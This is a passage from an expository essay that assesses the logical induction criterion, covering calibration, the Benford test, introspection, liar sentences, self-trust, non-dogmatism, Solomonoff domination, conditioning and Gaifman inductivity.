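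Starting out ignorant is not a flaw in a logical inductor, since the published algorithm also begins with no knowledge of arithmetic. But the result shows that a much worse definition could yield calibrated beliefs. Suppose someone ran a separate forecasting method on each of many lists of mathematical claims, and each claim was settled soon after its forecast. Each method would be calibrated on its own list, but if a claim appeared on one list and its negation on another, nothing would ensure that their probabilities summed to 1 on a given day. Together, these forecasts would not amount to good reasoning about logic, even with an excellent record.

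The analogy with weather is limited because a weather forecaster learns whether it rained before making the next forecast, while a market may have to price a billion more sentences before the first is settled. The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback is therefore the closest to the forecasting results, and calibration supports the criterion least there. The theorem on pseudorandom sequences doesn't require sentences to be settled promptly, and the fact that a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject gives us less reason to expect it.

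### Why the tests have to be continuous

The forecasters just described need random numbers. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, and Philip Dawid in the same year showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence. For example, if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent, every day with a forecast below 50 percent is rainy and every other day is dry, so the rule is miscalibrated on at least one of the two groups. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this problem because the weather must be settled before anyone sees the random choice.

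A logical inductor's prices come from a computation, so a mathematical sentence can refer to them. Let $\chi_n$ be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. It is decidable, because anyone can run the market's algorithm to check the price. Suppose a sharp test separates the days when the price of $\chi_n$ is below 50 cents from the rest. Then $\chi_n$ is true on every day in the first group and false on every day in the second, and no computable market could pass the test on both groups. Nothing could therefore satisfy a definition that required calibration under sharp tests.

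For continuous tests, however, *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) constructs a deterministic rule that passes every test whose weights change with the forecast at no more than some fixed rate. An observer can then recover ordinary calibration, up to a small error, by rounding the forecasts at random. For example, the observer would round 0.8606 up to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and down to 0.86 otherwise.

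The calibration theorems for logical inductors fall on the possible side of this divide and depend on similar mathematics. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) classifies Kakade and Foster's kind of calibration among methods that can find fixed points of arbitrary continuous functions, and the logical induction algorithm uses a fixed point to set its prices. One might therefore expect calibration from several definitions built on continuous tests and fixed points, so it is poor evidence for the logical induction definition in particular.

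This weaker calibration is probably also slow to achieve. According to Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, an efficient algorithm that achieved it with a low enough error rate could also be used to efficiently compute approximate Nash equilibria, the stable outcomes of games. Every problem in a large class called PPAD would then have an efficient solution, which they consider unlikely. The criterion doesn't conflict with this result because it sets no limit on the market's computing time or on how slowly the bias shrinks.

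### Whether the theorems were fitted to the proofs

The conditions in the calibration theorems can be justified independently of the proofs. This matters because "about 80 percent of the claims given 80 percent should be true" could become many different theorems, and the researchers may have added conditions until they could prove one. A record of verdicts needs decidable sentences, and the argument of Oakes and Dawid rules out sharp tests. Settling for a limit point is also reasonable because, in the blocks example, a reasoner with the right probabilities can have a record that never converges. Demanding convergence there would require the reasoner to predict digits that it can't predict. Checking forecasts on chosen subsequences was an earlier idea, which Foster and Vohra credit to Dawid.

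Statistical patterns have a better safeguard, a formal test that predates the criterion. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) considers the numbers $3\uparrow^n 3$, powers of 3 that grow so fast that nobody is ever likely to know the first digit of the third one. Among all powers of 3, a fraction $\log_{10}2$, or about 30.1 percent, begin with a 1. An algorithm passes the *Benford test* if the probability it assigns to $3\uparrow^n 3$ beginning with a 1 approaches $\log_{10}2$ as $n$ grows.

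An algorithm could pass by having the number 0.30103 written into it. The 2015 paper therefore adds a generalized test, which covers every sequence that looks like tosses of a biased coin. If a program $W$ of length $k(W)$ selects sentences from the sequence within a time limit, the share of true ones among the first $m$ selected must differ from $p$ by less than

$$\frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}$$

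for some constant $c$. Real coin tosses would almost surely stay within such a bound. On every sequence of this kind, the algorithm's probabilities must converge to $p$.

| | Generalized Benford test, 2015 | Theorem on pseudorandom sequences, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Decidable | Decidable |
| Tests for hidden patterns | Programs with a time limit | Efficient weightings that may use the market's prices |
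| Behaviour of the frequency | Approaches $p$ at a stated rate | Approaches $p$ at any rate |
| Time allowed for each probability | Limited | Any finite time |
| What must converge to $p$ | The probability of each sentence in turn | The price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ |

The central requirement is the same in both columns, so the researchers did not invent it to suit logical inductors, though they did change the details. Dropping the stated rate makes the 2016 theorem stronger because it must also cover sequences whose frequencies settle more slowly. Letting the tests use market prices makes it weaker because a sequence must look random to more tests before the theorem applies. Some such change was unavoidable because the market prices sentences about itself. For example, the verdicts on the sentences $\chi_n$ follow directly from the prices.

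Removing the time limit is a more serious concession. The 2015 paper proposes its test for methods of assigning probabilities *quickly*, and assigning 10 percent to a digit of pi is sensible mainly for someone who hasn't had time to calculate it. A logical inductor may take longer to compute its price than computing the digit itself would take. It still sets the price before the deductive process releases the answer, but the price may be useless to someone with a deadline.

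The 2015 algorithm runs within a time limit and passes the generalized test. This shows that a method can learn statistical patterns without having the other properties of a logical inductor. The 2015 paper left open whether its algorithm's probabilities converge for undecidable sentences, and whether any algorithm could pass the test while its probabilities approached a coherent assignment. Logical inductors have coherent limits and learn the frequencies of pseudorandom sequences, but they do so without the time limit that made the original question hard.

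## Knowing and trusting its own beliefs

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, and arithmetic can describe programs. So some of the sentences the market has to price are about the market itself, such as "on day 1,000, the twin prime conjecture costs more than 70 cents". According to the list of desiderata, a good reasoner should know what it believes and expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, both of which are hard for a formal reasoner.

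### Why self-knowledge is dangerous

Each of the sentences $\chi_n$ that ruled out calibration under sharp tests is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. They come from Gödel's diagonal lemma, a method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. They are also a problem for any reasoner that knows its own prices exactly, because knowing the price of such a sentence always gives the reasoner a reason to set a different one. If the price is below 50 cents, the reasoner can infer that the sentence is true, so the price should be a dollar. If the price is 50 cents or more, the reasoner can infer that the sentence is false, so the price should be zero.

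Proof systems have a related limit. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Martin Löb proved a more general theorem in 1955. It states that if PA proves, for some sentence $\phi$, that $\phi$ is true if it has a proof in PA, then PA also proves $\phi$ itself. Gödel's result is the case where $\phi$ is "0=1". Since PA refutes "0=1", proving that 0=1 is true if it has a proof is equivalent to proving that it has no proof, which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove 0=1.

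Mathematicians nevertheless trust proofs that they expect to find next year. Garrabrant and colleagues point to this ordinary confidence as a reason to hope that probabilities can provide a kind of self-trust that proofs cannot. (Confidence that the axioms will never produce a contradiction is a separate matter, which depends on how the market treats undecidable sentences.)

### Knowing today's prices

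The *introspection* theorem concerns an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\phi_n$ and an interval from $a_n$ to $b_n$ for each day. The bounds may depend continuously on market prices. For any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n>0$ that shrink to zero, there are errors $\varepsilon_n>0$, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\in(a_n+\delta_n,\,b_n-\delta_n)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n<\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)<b_n\text{”})>1-\varepsilon_n,$$

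$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\notin(a_n-\delta_n,\,b_n+\delta_n)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n<\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)<b_n\text{”})<\varepsilon_n.$$

Inside the quotation marks, $\mathbb{P}_n$ stands for a description of the market's program. Outside them, it stands for the price that the program sets.

Suppose the interval runs from 70 to 80 cents and the margin is one cent. If $\phi_n$ costs 72 cents on a late enough day, the claim that its price lies in the interval costs nearly a dollar. If $\phi_n$ costs 60 cents, the claim costs almost nothing. If $\phi_n$ costs 70.5 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing about the claim's price, because 70.5 is within one cent of the interval's edge.

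A trader enforces this by buying underpriced claims about the market's prices. If $\phi_n$ costs 72 cents and the claim that its price lies in the interval costs only 40 cents, the trader buys the claim. It gains 60 cents when the deductive process eventually confirms what the market's program did on day $n$. The theorem needs a margin because the trader has to reduce its orders gradually near the ends of the interval.

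If the bounds are fixed numbers, the claims about prices also form an efficiently computable sequence, so the theorem applies to them. The market learns that it believes $\phi_n$, then that it believes that it believes $\phi_n$, and so on for any fixed number of levels. Garrabrant and colleagues doubted whether a good reasoner needs this regress, but a logical inductor has it without any extra rule. The theorem sets no limit on how long each level takes to learn.

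### The price of a liar sentence

For any rational $p$ between 0 and 1, let $\chi_n^p$ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day $n$ is below $p$. With $p=0.8$, a trader that could switch abruptly from buying at prices below 0.8 to selling at 0.8 or above would profit at every price.

| Price on day $n$ | Is the sentence true? | Profitable trade | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|
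| 50 cents | Yes | Buy | 50 cents |
| 79 cents | Yes | Buy | 21 cents |
| 80 cents | No | Sell | 80 cents |
| 90 cents | No | Sell | 90 cents |

The profit is always more than 20 cents, so this trader would exploit any market. But the criterion admits only continuous traders. A continuous trader might order $100\times(0.8-x)$ shares at a price of $x$ dollars, buying or selling at most one share. It buys a whole share at 79 cents and half a share at 79.5 cents, and it sells half a share at 80.5 cents. At exactly 80 cents it does nothing, so it makes no money even though the sentence is false at that price.

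Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n^p)=p,$$

a result they call *paradox resistance*. If the price were below $p$ by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on all of those days. A continuous trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the dollar and repeat. If the price were above $p$ by a fixed amount infinitely often, the trader could sell instead. Since no efficient trader can exploit the market, the price must approach $p$.

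The price must also stay unpredictable. If it always settled just above 80 cents, every sentence in the sequence would be false and a trader could profit by selling, and if it always settled just below, a trader could profit by buying. The unbiasedness theorem from the previous section implies that if the share of true sentences converges, it converges to 80 percent. In that case the price is just below 80 cents on about four days in five, and no efficient continuous test can reliably pick out which days.

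Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to having a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80 percent. Being surer than that would make the claim false, and being less sure would make it true, so your confidence ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

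It is less obvious that this is the best belief to have. If a reasoner always settled at 79.9 percent, every claim in the sequence would be true, and the reasoner's average squared error would be about 0.04. A logical inductor's would be about 0.16 if four-fifths of the claims were true. But a trader could exploit the more accurate reasoner by buying every claim for 79.9 cents and collecting a dollar on each. Someone who cares more about accuracy than about betting losses could therefore deny that paradox resistance is a virtue, although these claims are unusual because a reasoner can make them true by choosing what to believe.

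### Two earlier answers

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had proposed a similar treatment of self-reference three years earlier. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the four researchers' result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They replaced truth with probability. They added a symbol $P$ to the language to stand for the reasoner's own probabilities and looked for a coherent assignment $\mathbb{P}$ such that, for all rational $a$ and $b$,

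$$a<\mathbb{P}(\phi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{P}(\text{“}a<P(\phi)<b\text{”})=1.$$

Suppose $\phi$ says that its own probability is below one half. If the assignment gave $\phi$ less than one half, the principle would make the reasoner certain of this, and so certain of $\phi$. If the assignment gave it more than one half, the reasoner would be certain that $\phi$ was false. So $\phi$ must have a probability of exactly one half. The reasoner is then certain that the probability lies within any given distance of one half, but uncertain which side it is on. The probability a logical inductor assigns to such a sentence also approaches one half, and the inductor is likewise uncertain about the side.

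The 2013 proof used a fixed-point theorem to show that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute it, because no program can give probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable sentence. Logical inductors are computable because they are coherent only in the limit. Their introspection theorem also concerns the changing beliefs of a reasoner that is still thinking, whereas the 2013 principle describes a single finished set of beliefs.

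In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), Catrin Campbell-Moore adapted Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences, such as the liar, are neither true nor false. In her version, some sentences have only a range of probabilities. She argues that principles such as introspection should use a truth predicate to get from a sentence's name to what the sentence asserts, and that introspection stated this way is consistent. A logical inductor instead gives every sentence a single price, and its beliefs about that price can be slightly imprecise.

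The truth-teller, a sentence that asserts its own truth, is a related puzzle. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to analyze it in the 2013 framework. The market version is true exactly if its own price is above 50 cents. A price near a dollar makes it true and a price near zero makes it false, so either price is accurate. On late days, a logical inductor's price for it must be close to zero, 50 cents or a dollar, but the betting argument does not determine which.

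The 2013 principle has almost the same form as the introspection theorem, so the researchers did not invent that form to suit what they could prove about logical inductors. But their institute had long been interested in the question, so introspection was a success they had sought.

### One device, two jobs

The continuity condition ensures that suitable prices exist and also protects the market from liar sentences. One condition that solves both problems seems like better evidence for the definition than two separate conditions would be, because a definition with fewer adjustable parts is harder to overfit. A market that meets the criterion also gives sensible prices to sentences about itself, even though the criterion has no special rule for them.

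However, the two problems are connected. The market must price every sentence of arithmetic, including $\chi_n^p$, and traders may bet on all of them, so any proof that suitable prices exist must already deal with the liar sentence. If traders can change their bets abruptly as prices move, the liar sentence has no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example when they introduce the continuity condition, so they knew both reasons for the condition when they imposed it. The 2013 result had also combined a fixed-point theorem with a blur around exact values. Solving both problems with continuity should therefore not count as two independent successes.

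The existence of stable prices does not guarantee introspection. Restricting traders to continuous strategies makes the criterion easier to satisfy, but it could have left them too weak to exploit, and so correct, a market that was wrong about its own prices. Continuous traders allow stable prices to exist and still force the market's beliefs about its own prices to be accurate, to within a margin that shrinks to zero. This is evidence that the continuity condition is well chosen. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the criterion, such as the polynomial limit on computing time.

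### Trusting tomorrow's prices

In ordinary probability theory, a person's present belief is an average of the beliefs that new evidence might lead to. Suppose a detective thinks there is an even chance that a search will turn up a glove. If it does, she will be 90 percent sure that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, and if it does not, 30 percent. She should be 60 percent sure now. A logical inductor's beliefs also change because it thinks for longer, but a similar rule holds, which Garrabrant and colleagues call *no expected net update*:

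$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)\approx_n\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}\big).$$

The left side is today's price of $\phi_n$, and the right side is today's expected value of its price on a later day, $f(n)$. The symbol $\approx_n$ means that the difference between the two sides tends to zero. The sentences must form an efficiently computable sequence, and $f$ must be a *deferral function*, such as $2^n$, meaning that $f(n)>n$ and a program can compute $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$ itself. In their slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues stated the related theorem on self-trust for any computable $f$ with $f(n)>n$. The full paper has the narrower condition, which ensures that an efficient trader can recognize when day $f(n)$ has arrived.

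An example shows why the two sides have to agree. Suppose $\phi_n$ costs 40 cents today, but the market's expected price for it on day $f(n)$ is 60 cents. A trader buys a share for 40 cents. It also sells, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares in claims about the price of $\phi_n$ on day $f(n)$, chosen so that the bundle pays out roughly that price. On day $f(n)$, the trader sells its share of $\phi_n$ at that day's price, which covers what it owes on the bundle. It keeps about 20 cents whether the price has gone up or down.

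No expected net update concerns only the average later price. The *self-trust* theorem concerns what the market believes about $\phi_n$ in the cases where it will later be confident:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)\cdot\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)>p_n)\text{”}\big)\;\gtrsim_n\;p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)>p_n)\text{”}\big).$$

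- $\mathbf{1}(\phi_n)$ is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false.
- $p_n$ is the threshold for later confidence. It may depend continuously on market prices.
- $\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(x>p_n)$ is a tapered test of whether $x$ is above the threshold, like the weights in the calibration theorem. It rises from 0 at $p_n$ to 1 at $p_n+\delta_n$, where $\delta_n$ is a positive margin that a program can compute efficiently.
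- $\gtrsim_n$ means that the left side may fall short of the right side only by an amount that tends to zero.

Dividing both sides by the expected value on the right shows that, roughly, the market's current probability for $\phi$, conditional on its later price for $\phi$ being above $p$, is at least $p$. For example, if the market assigns a 20 percent probability to its later price being above 90 cents, it must assign at least about 18 percent to both the price being that high and $\phi$ being true.

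This division is safe only if the chance of later confidence does not shrink to zero. If that chance is 0.01% and the permitted shortfall is still 1%, the inequality places no useful constraint on the rare cases in which the market will become confident.

The taper matters for self-trust too, because a sharp threshold would require a logical inductor to believe sentences that it can refute. Suppose $\phi_n$ is true exactly if its price on day $f(n)$ is below 50 cents. A logical inductor that learned the later price would be exactly 50 cents would correctly conclude that $\phi_n$ is false. If it learned only that the later price would be extremely close to 50 cents, it would give $\phi_n$ a probability of about one half.

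These results about later prices are weak evidence for the criterion by themselves, because a market that always prices every sentence at 50 cents satisfies both. Every expected value in that market is one half, so today's price equals the expected later price, and the self-trust inequality reduces to $\tfrac12\ge\tfrac12p_n$. Yet this market never learns anything. It fails the introspection theorem because it gives only even odds to the true claim that its price for $\phi_n$ lies between 40 and 60 cents, and it fails paradox resistance whenever $p$ is not one half.

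The formal theorem is therefore weaker than the desideratum, which requires the reasoner to expect its later beliefs to be *more accurate*. In his 2016 talk abstract, Critch described the result as the reasoner assigning high probability to "its own predictions being accurate". Self-trust supports that description only when combined with self-knowledge and learning.

### When not to trust a later opinion

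Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether people should defer to their later opinions at all. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*:

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A\mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=r\big)=r.$$

If you learn that you will later be 70 percent sure of rain, you should be 70 percent sure now. Van Fraassen supported this principle with a betting argument. If someone violates it, a bookie who knows their opinions can offer them a series of bets, some now and some later, that together guarantee them a loss.

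David Christensen objected in 1991 with the example of a drug that convinces people they can fly. If you learn that you are about to take it, you should expect to become confident that you can fly, but you should not become confident now. He also questioned the betting argument. A bookie can guarantee a profit by betting with a husband and wife who disagree, but this does not make either of them irrational. A person's present and later selves may disagree for equally good reasons.

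Forgetting raises the same difficulty without any drug. William Talbott pointed out in the same year that someone who remembers eating spaghetti tonight can expect to have forgotten it in a year, and may then give it a probability of only 10 percent, based on how often they eat spaghetti. Expecting this gives them no reason to doubt now that they ate spaghetti tonight.

These examples show that self-trust is desirable only when the later opinion comes from a reliable process with at least as much information. Both conditions hold in the theorem about logical inductors, because the later prices come from the same program, which no efficient trader can exploit, and the proofs available on day $n$ remain available on day $f(n)$. The theorem covers only what the program would output, not what a faulty machine running it might display.

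We can try to recreate Christensen's drug by spoiling a logical inductor's prices. If we set every price to zero on day 23, the market is still a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. Self-trust concerns only the long run, so it does not determine how much the market should trust its day 23 prices beforehand. If we instead spoil the prices on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever, a trader can buy "1+1=2" for nothing on each of those days and collect a dollar every time, so the market is no longer a logical inductor and the theorem does not apply. Self-trust therefore never requires a logical inductor to defer to a later self it has good reason to distrust, but it also gives no guidance to a reasoner who suspects its judgement may fail.

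## Caution about undecidable sentences

A trader that corrects a market's beliefs about its own prices eventually collects its money, because the deductive process reports what the market's program did. No such report ever comes for an undecidable sentence, yet the criterion still limits what one can cost. The price of every sentence approaches a limit, since a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the axioms neither prove nor refute $\phi$, its limiting price satisfies

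$$0<\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)<1.$$

This property is called *non-dogmatism*. It resembles Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A reasoner who learns only by Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1, whatever the evidence. A logical inductor can recover even if its prices on one day are badly wrong, and the theorem restricts only the limits of its prices.

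### Spending a dollar by halves

The trader from the comparison with Dutch books buys one share of an undecidable sentence at 50 cents and another each time the price halves. If the price sinks towards zero, this trader exploits the market. Its position changes as follows.

| Price of the latest share | Shares held | Total spent | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
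| 50 cents | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 25 cents | 2 | $0.75 | −$0.75 | +$1.25 |
| 12.5 cents | 3 | $0.875 | −$0.875 | +$2.125 |
| 6.25 cents | 4 | $0.9375 | −$0.9375 | +$3.0625 |
| About 0.1 cents | 10 | $0.999 | −$0.999 | +$9.001 |

The axioms do not refute the sentence, so some world in which it is true remains plausible every day, and the gains in the last column always count. The trader buys each share in fractions as the price passes the threshold, to keep its orders continuous. If the price of an unprovable sentence rose towards a dollar instead, the price of its negation would fall towards zero, and the same trader could buy the negation.

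If the price settles at 1 cent, the trader stops after six purchases, because the seventh requires a price of about 0.78 cents. The trader is at most about 5 dollars ahead, so it doesn't exploit the market. Non-dogmatism keeps the price away from zero but does not determine how far away.

### Theories with infinitely many axioms

A reasoner can give every axiom of a theory a positive probability and still give the whole theory a probability of zero. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms. Suppose a reasoner starts from pure logic, knows nothing about the symbol for "is a member of", and treats each axiom as an independent fair coin toss. It gives the first ten axioms together a probability of 1 in 1,024 and all of them together a probability of zero.

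*Uniform non-dogmatism* excludes this reasoner. If a program can list sentences $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ that are jointly consistent with the axioms, then there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi_n)\ge\varepsilon$ for every $n$. If ZFC is consistent and $\phi_n$ is the conjunction of its first $n$ axioms, the theorem gives the whole theory a probability of at least $\varepsilon$.

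For single sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues also relate the minimum price to simplicity. Let $\kappa(\phi)$ be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print $\phi$. Then there is a constant $C>0$ such that every sentence the axioms do not refute satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)\ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)},$$

and every sentence they do not prove has a limiting price of at most $1-C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$. These are the *Occam bounds*. Ten extra bits of description make the minimum about a thousand times smaller. The length of the sentence itself matters less, since a short program can print a very long sentence with a regular pattern. The minimum can be tiny, though. If $C$ were 0.1, a sentence with a 20-bit description could end at a price of one ten-millionth of a dollar.

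### Learning from data

Undecidable sentences can also stand for facts about the world. Suppose we add symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ to the language, where $b_n$ means that it rained on day $n$. The axioms don't mention rain, so they neither prove nor disprove any finite weather record. A reasoner with sensible probabilities for these records could learn about the weather by conditioning on what it observes.

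The standard of comparison here is Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which rests on a *universal semimeasure*. One way to define it is to feed random bits to a universal computer and let $M(\sigma)$ be the probability that the output begins with the string $\sigma$. Strings that a short program can print get large weights, because random bits are fairly likely to spell out a short program. The computer may also stop printing, so the weights of the two one-bit extensions of a string can sum to less than the weight of the string, which is why $M$ is only a semimeasure. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting prices *dominate* $M$, meaning that for some constant $C>0$ and every string $\sigma$,

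$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)\ge C\,M(\sigma),$$

where $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$ is the limiting price of the claim that the first bits match $\sigma$.

Domination limits how often the reasoner can be badly surprised. Suppose a program can print the whole weather record, and domination keeps the reasoner's probability for every opening stretch of it at one in a million or higher. Each time the reasoner gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the record so far falls by at least half. Twenty such mistakes would bring it below one in a million, so the reasoner makes fewer than twenty, however long the record is.

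The proof that the market dominates $M$ uses a family of traders who each risk at most a dollar. Trader $k$ buys shares in strings whose price is less than $1/(2k+2)$ of their weight under $M$. By the time it has spent 50 cents, the average payout of its shares, weighted by $M$, is at least $k+1$ dollars. Some string must pay at least the average, so the trader's possible gain is at least $k$ dollars. If the market did not dominate $M$, every trader would find enough of these underpriced strings to spend 50 cents, and Garrabrant and colleagues derive a contradiction from this.

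The semimeasure does not dominate the market in return. By uniform non-dogmatism, a logical inductor gives positive probability to the bits spelling out a complete and consistent extension of PA. The universal semimeasure gives them probability zero, because otherwise a program could compute such an extension bit by bit, approximating the weights and choosing the heavier option each time, which no program can do. Conditioning a universal semimeasure on more axioms of PA each day therefore does not produce a good reasoner about arithmetic. The probability of the axioms would shrink to zero, and the conditional probabilities, which have it as their denominator, might become unreliable.

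A logical inductor avoids this problem. Its conditional prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, a theorem called *closure under conditioning*. The theorem also holds for an infinite list of axioms added one a day, provided a program can produce the list efficiently. Conditioning a logical inductor over pure logic on the axioms of PA therefore gives a logical inductor over PA.

The proof turns a trader that could exploit the conditional prices into one that could exploit the original prices. Suppose $\psi$ costs 50 cents and "$\phi$ and $\psi$" costs 20 cents, so $\phi$ costs 40 cents given $\psi$. To imitate buying $\phi$ at this price, the trader buys one share of the conjunction for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of $\psi$ for 20 cents. If $\psi$ is false, both holdings are worthless and the trader breaks even. If $\psi$ is true, it gains 60 cents when $\phi$ is true and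 loses 40 cents when $\phi$ is false, as if it had bought $\phi$ for 40 cents. Conditional prices are ratios that would become meaningless if the price of the added axioms shrank to zero, and uniform non-dogmatism ensures that it does not.

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a logical inductor performs empirical induction when conditioned on sentences it knows nothing about, and logical induction when conditioned on mathematical ones. If so, a single criterion about traders covers both kinds of induction. But the claim about empirical induction is weaker, because domination concerns only the limiting prices, which no reasoner ever finishes computing.

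### How easily a poor reasoner can be cautious

On their own, these minimum prices are poor evidence for the criterion. Suppose a market prices every proved sentence at a dollar, every refuted one at nothing, and everything else at 50 cents. Its limiting price for every undecidable sentence is 50 cents, so it satisfies non-dogmatism, uniform non-dogmatism and the Occam bounds. It also dominates the universal semimeasure, because it prices every weather record at 50 cents and the semimeasure gives no record a weight above 1. But its prices for the eight possible records of the first three days add up to 4 dollars, when they should add up to 1 dollar because exactly one record is true.

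When a reasoner's limiting prices are coherent, those for the eight records sum to one dollar. This constraint makes it harder to give every consistent theory a share of that dollar, as the coin-tossing reasoner shows, so caution and coherence together are better evidence than either alone. They still do not exclude the slowed-down logical inductor, because it has the same limits.

Conditioning is a better test. If a market prices every undecided sentence at 50 cents, its conditional price given $\psi$ is 50 cents divided by 50 cents, or 100 percent, for both $\phi$ and its negation, whenever all the sentences involved are undecided. Closure under conditioning rules out such prices.

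The researchers had also sought non-dogmatism from the start, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their whole approach as Solomonoff-style, so domination was not a surprise either. But uniform non-dogmatism and domination both had formal statements before the criterion existed.

### Sure of every case but not of the rule

Non-dogmatism has a less welcome consequence for general claims about numbers. The consistency of PA is one of them, because it says that for every $n$, no proof of a contradiction has $n$ or fewer symbols. A logical inductor over PA learns to trust the axioms for proofs of any length that a program can specify. If $f$ is a computable function, then

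$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“no proof of a contradiction from PA has } f(n) \text{ or fewer symbols”})=1.$$

If PA is consistent, then for any computable function $f$, a logical inductor over PA assigns a probability approaching 1, as $n$ grows, to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ or fewer symbols. This follows from provability induction, because an exhaustive search through all strings of up to $f(n)$ symbols proves the $n$th claim. The same holds for claims about the stronger theory ZFC, provided that ZFC is consistent.

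Garrabrant and colleagues call these two results unimpressive on their own, since anyone could match them by assuming every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But that rule is wrong about every inconsistent theory until the contradiction is found. If a program can efficiently list inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's day-$n$ price for "the $n$th theory is inconsistent" approaches a dollar as $n$ grows, however long the shortest proof of a contradiction is.

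A logical inductor's price for the general claim "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because PA neither proves nor refutes the claim. The price stays below $1 because PA cannot rule out worlds that contain *non-standard* numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. In some of these worlds, a non-standard number encodes a "proof" of a contradiction.

The same split appears with programs that run forever when PA cannot prove that they do. A logical inductor always leaves some probability that such a program will halt. But given an efficiently computable sequence of such programs, the probability it assigns on day $n$ to "the $n$th program halts within $f(n)$ steps" approaches zero.

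Gaifman inductivity requires confidence in a true universal claim to approach certainty as instances accumulate. A logical inductor over PA does not meet this requirement for the consistency of PA. More instances do not help, because the inductor's limiting probability for each one is already 1, and conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 leaves all other probabilities unchanged.

This is compatible with Joseph Doob's 1953 theorem about learning, which applies to hypotheses that the complete data would settle. Doob showed that a Bayesian reasoner's probability for such a hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except on data sequences that together have probability zero (Gong et al., 2021). The ordinary instances do not settle the consistency of PA for a logical inductor, because the inductor gives some probability to worlds in which every ordinary instance is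 true and the general claim is false.

### Why no computable reasoner can have everything

Sawin and Demski's result about Gaifman inductivity concerns two kinds of sentence. A $\Pi_1$ sentence says that every number passes some mechanical check. One example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A $\Pi_2$ sentence says that for every number there is another such that the pair passes a check, as in "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes". According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a reasoner that comes to believe true $\Pi_1$ sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true $\Pi_2$ sentences.

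A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Take a reasoner whose probabilities $\mathbb{P}_1,\mathbb{P}_2,\dots$ come from a program and converge. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence $G$ that is true exactly if

$$\text{for every } k \text{ there is a day } n>k \text{ with } \mathbb{P}_n(G)<1/k.$$

1. Suppose $G$ is false. Then for some $k$, the probability of $G$ is at least $1/k$ on every day after day $k$. Call this claim $A$. Anyone can check any single day by running the program, so $A$ is a true $\Pi_1$ sentence, and by Gaifman inductivity its probability approaches 1.
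2. $A$ and $G$ contradict each other. For any reasoner whose limiting probabilities for two contradictory sentences sum to at most 1, the probability of $G$ must therefore approach 0.
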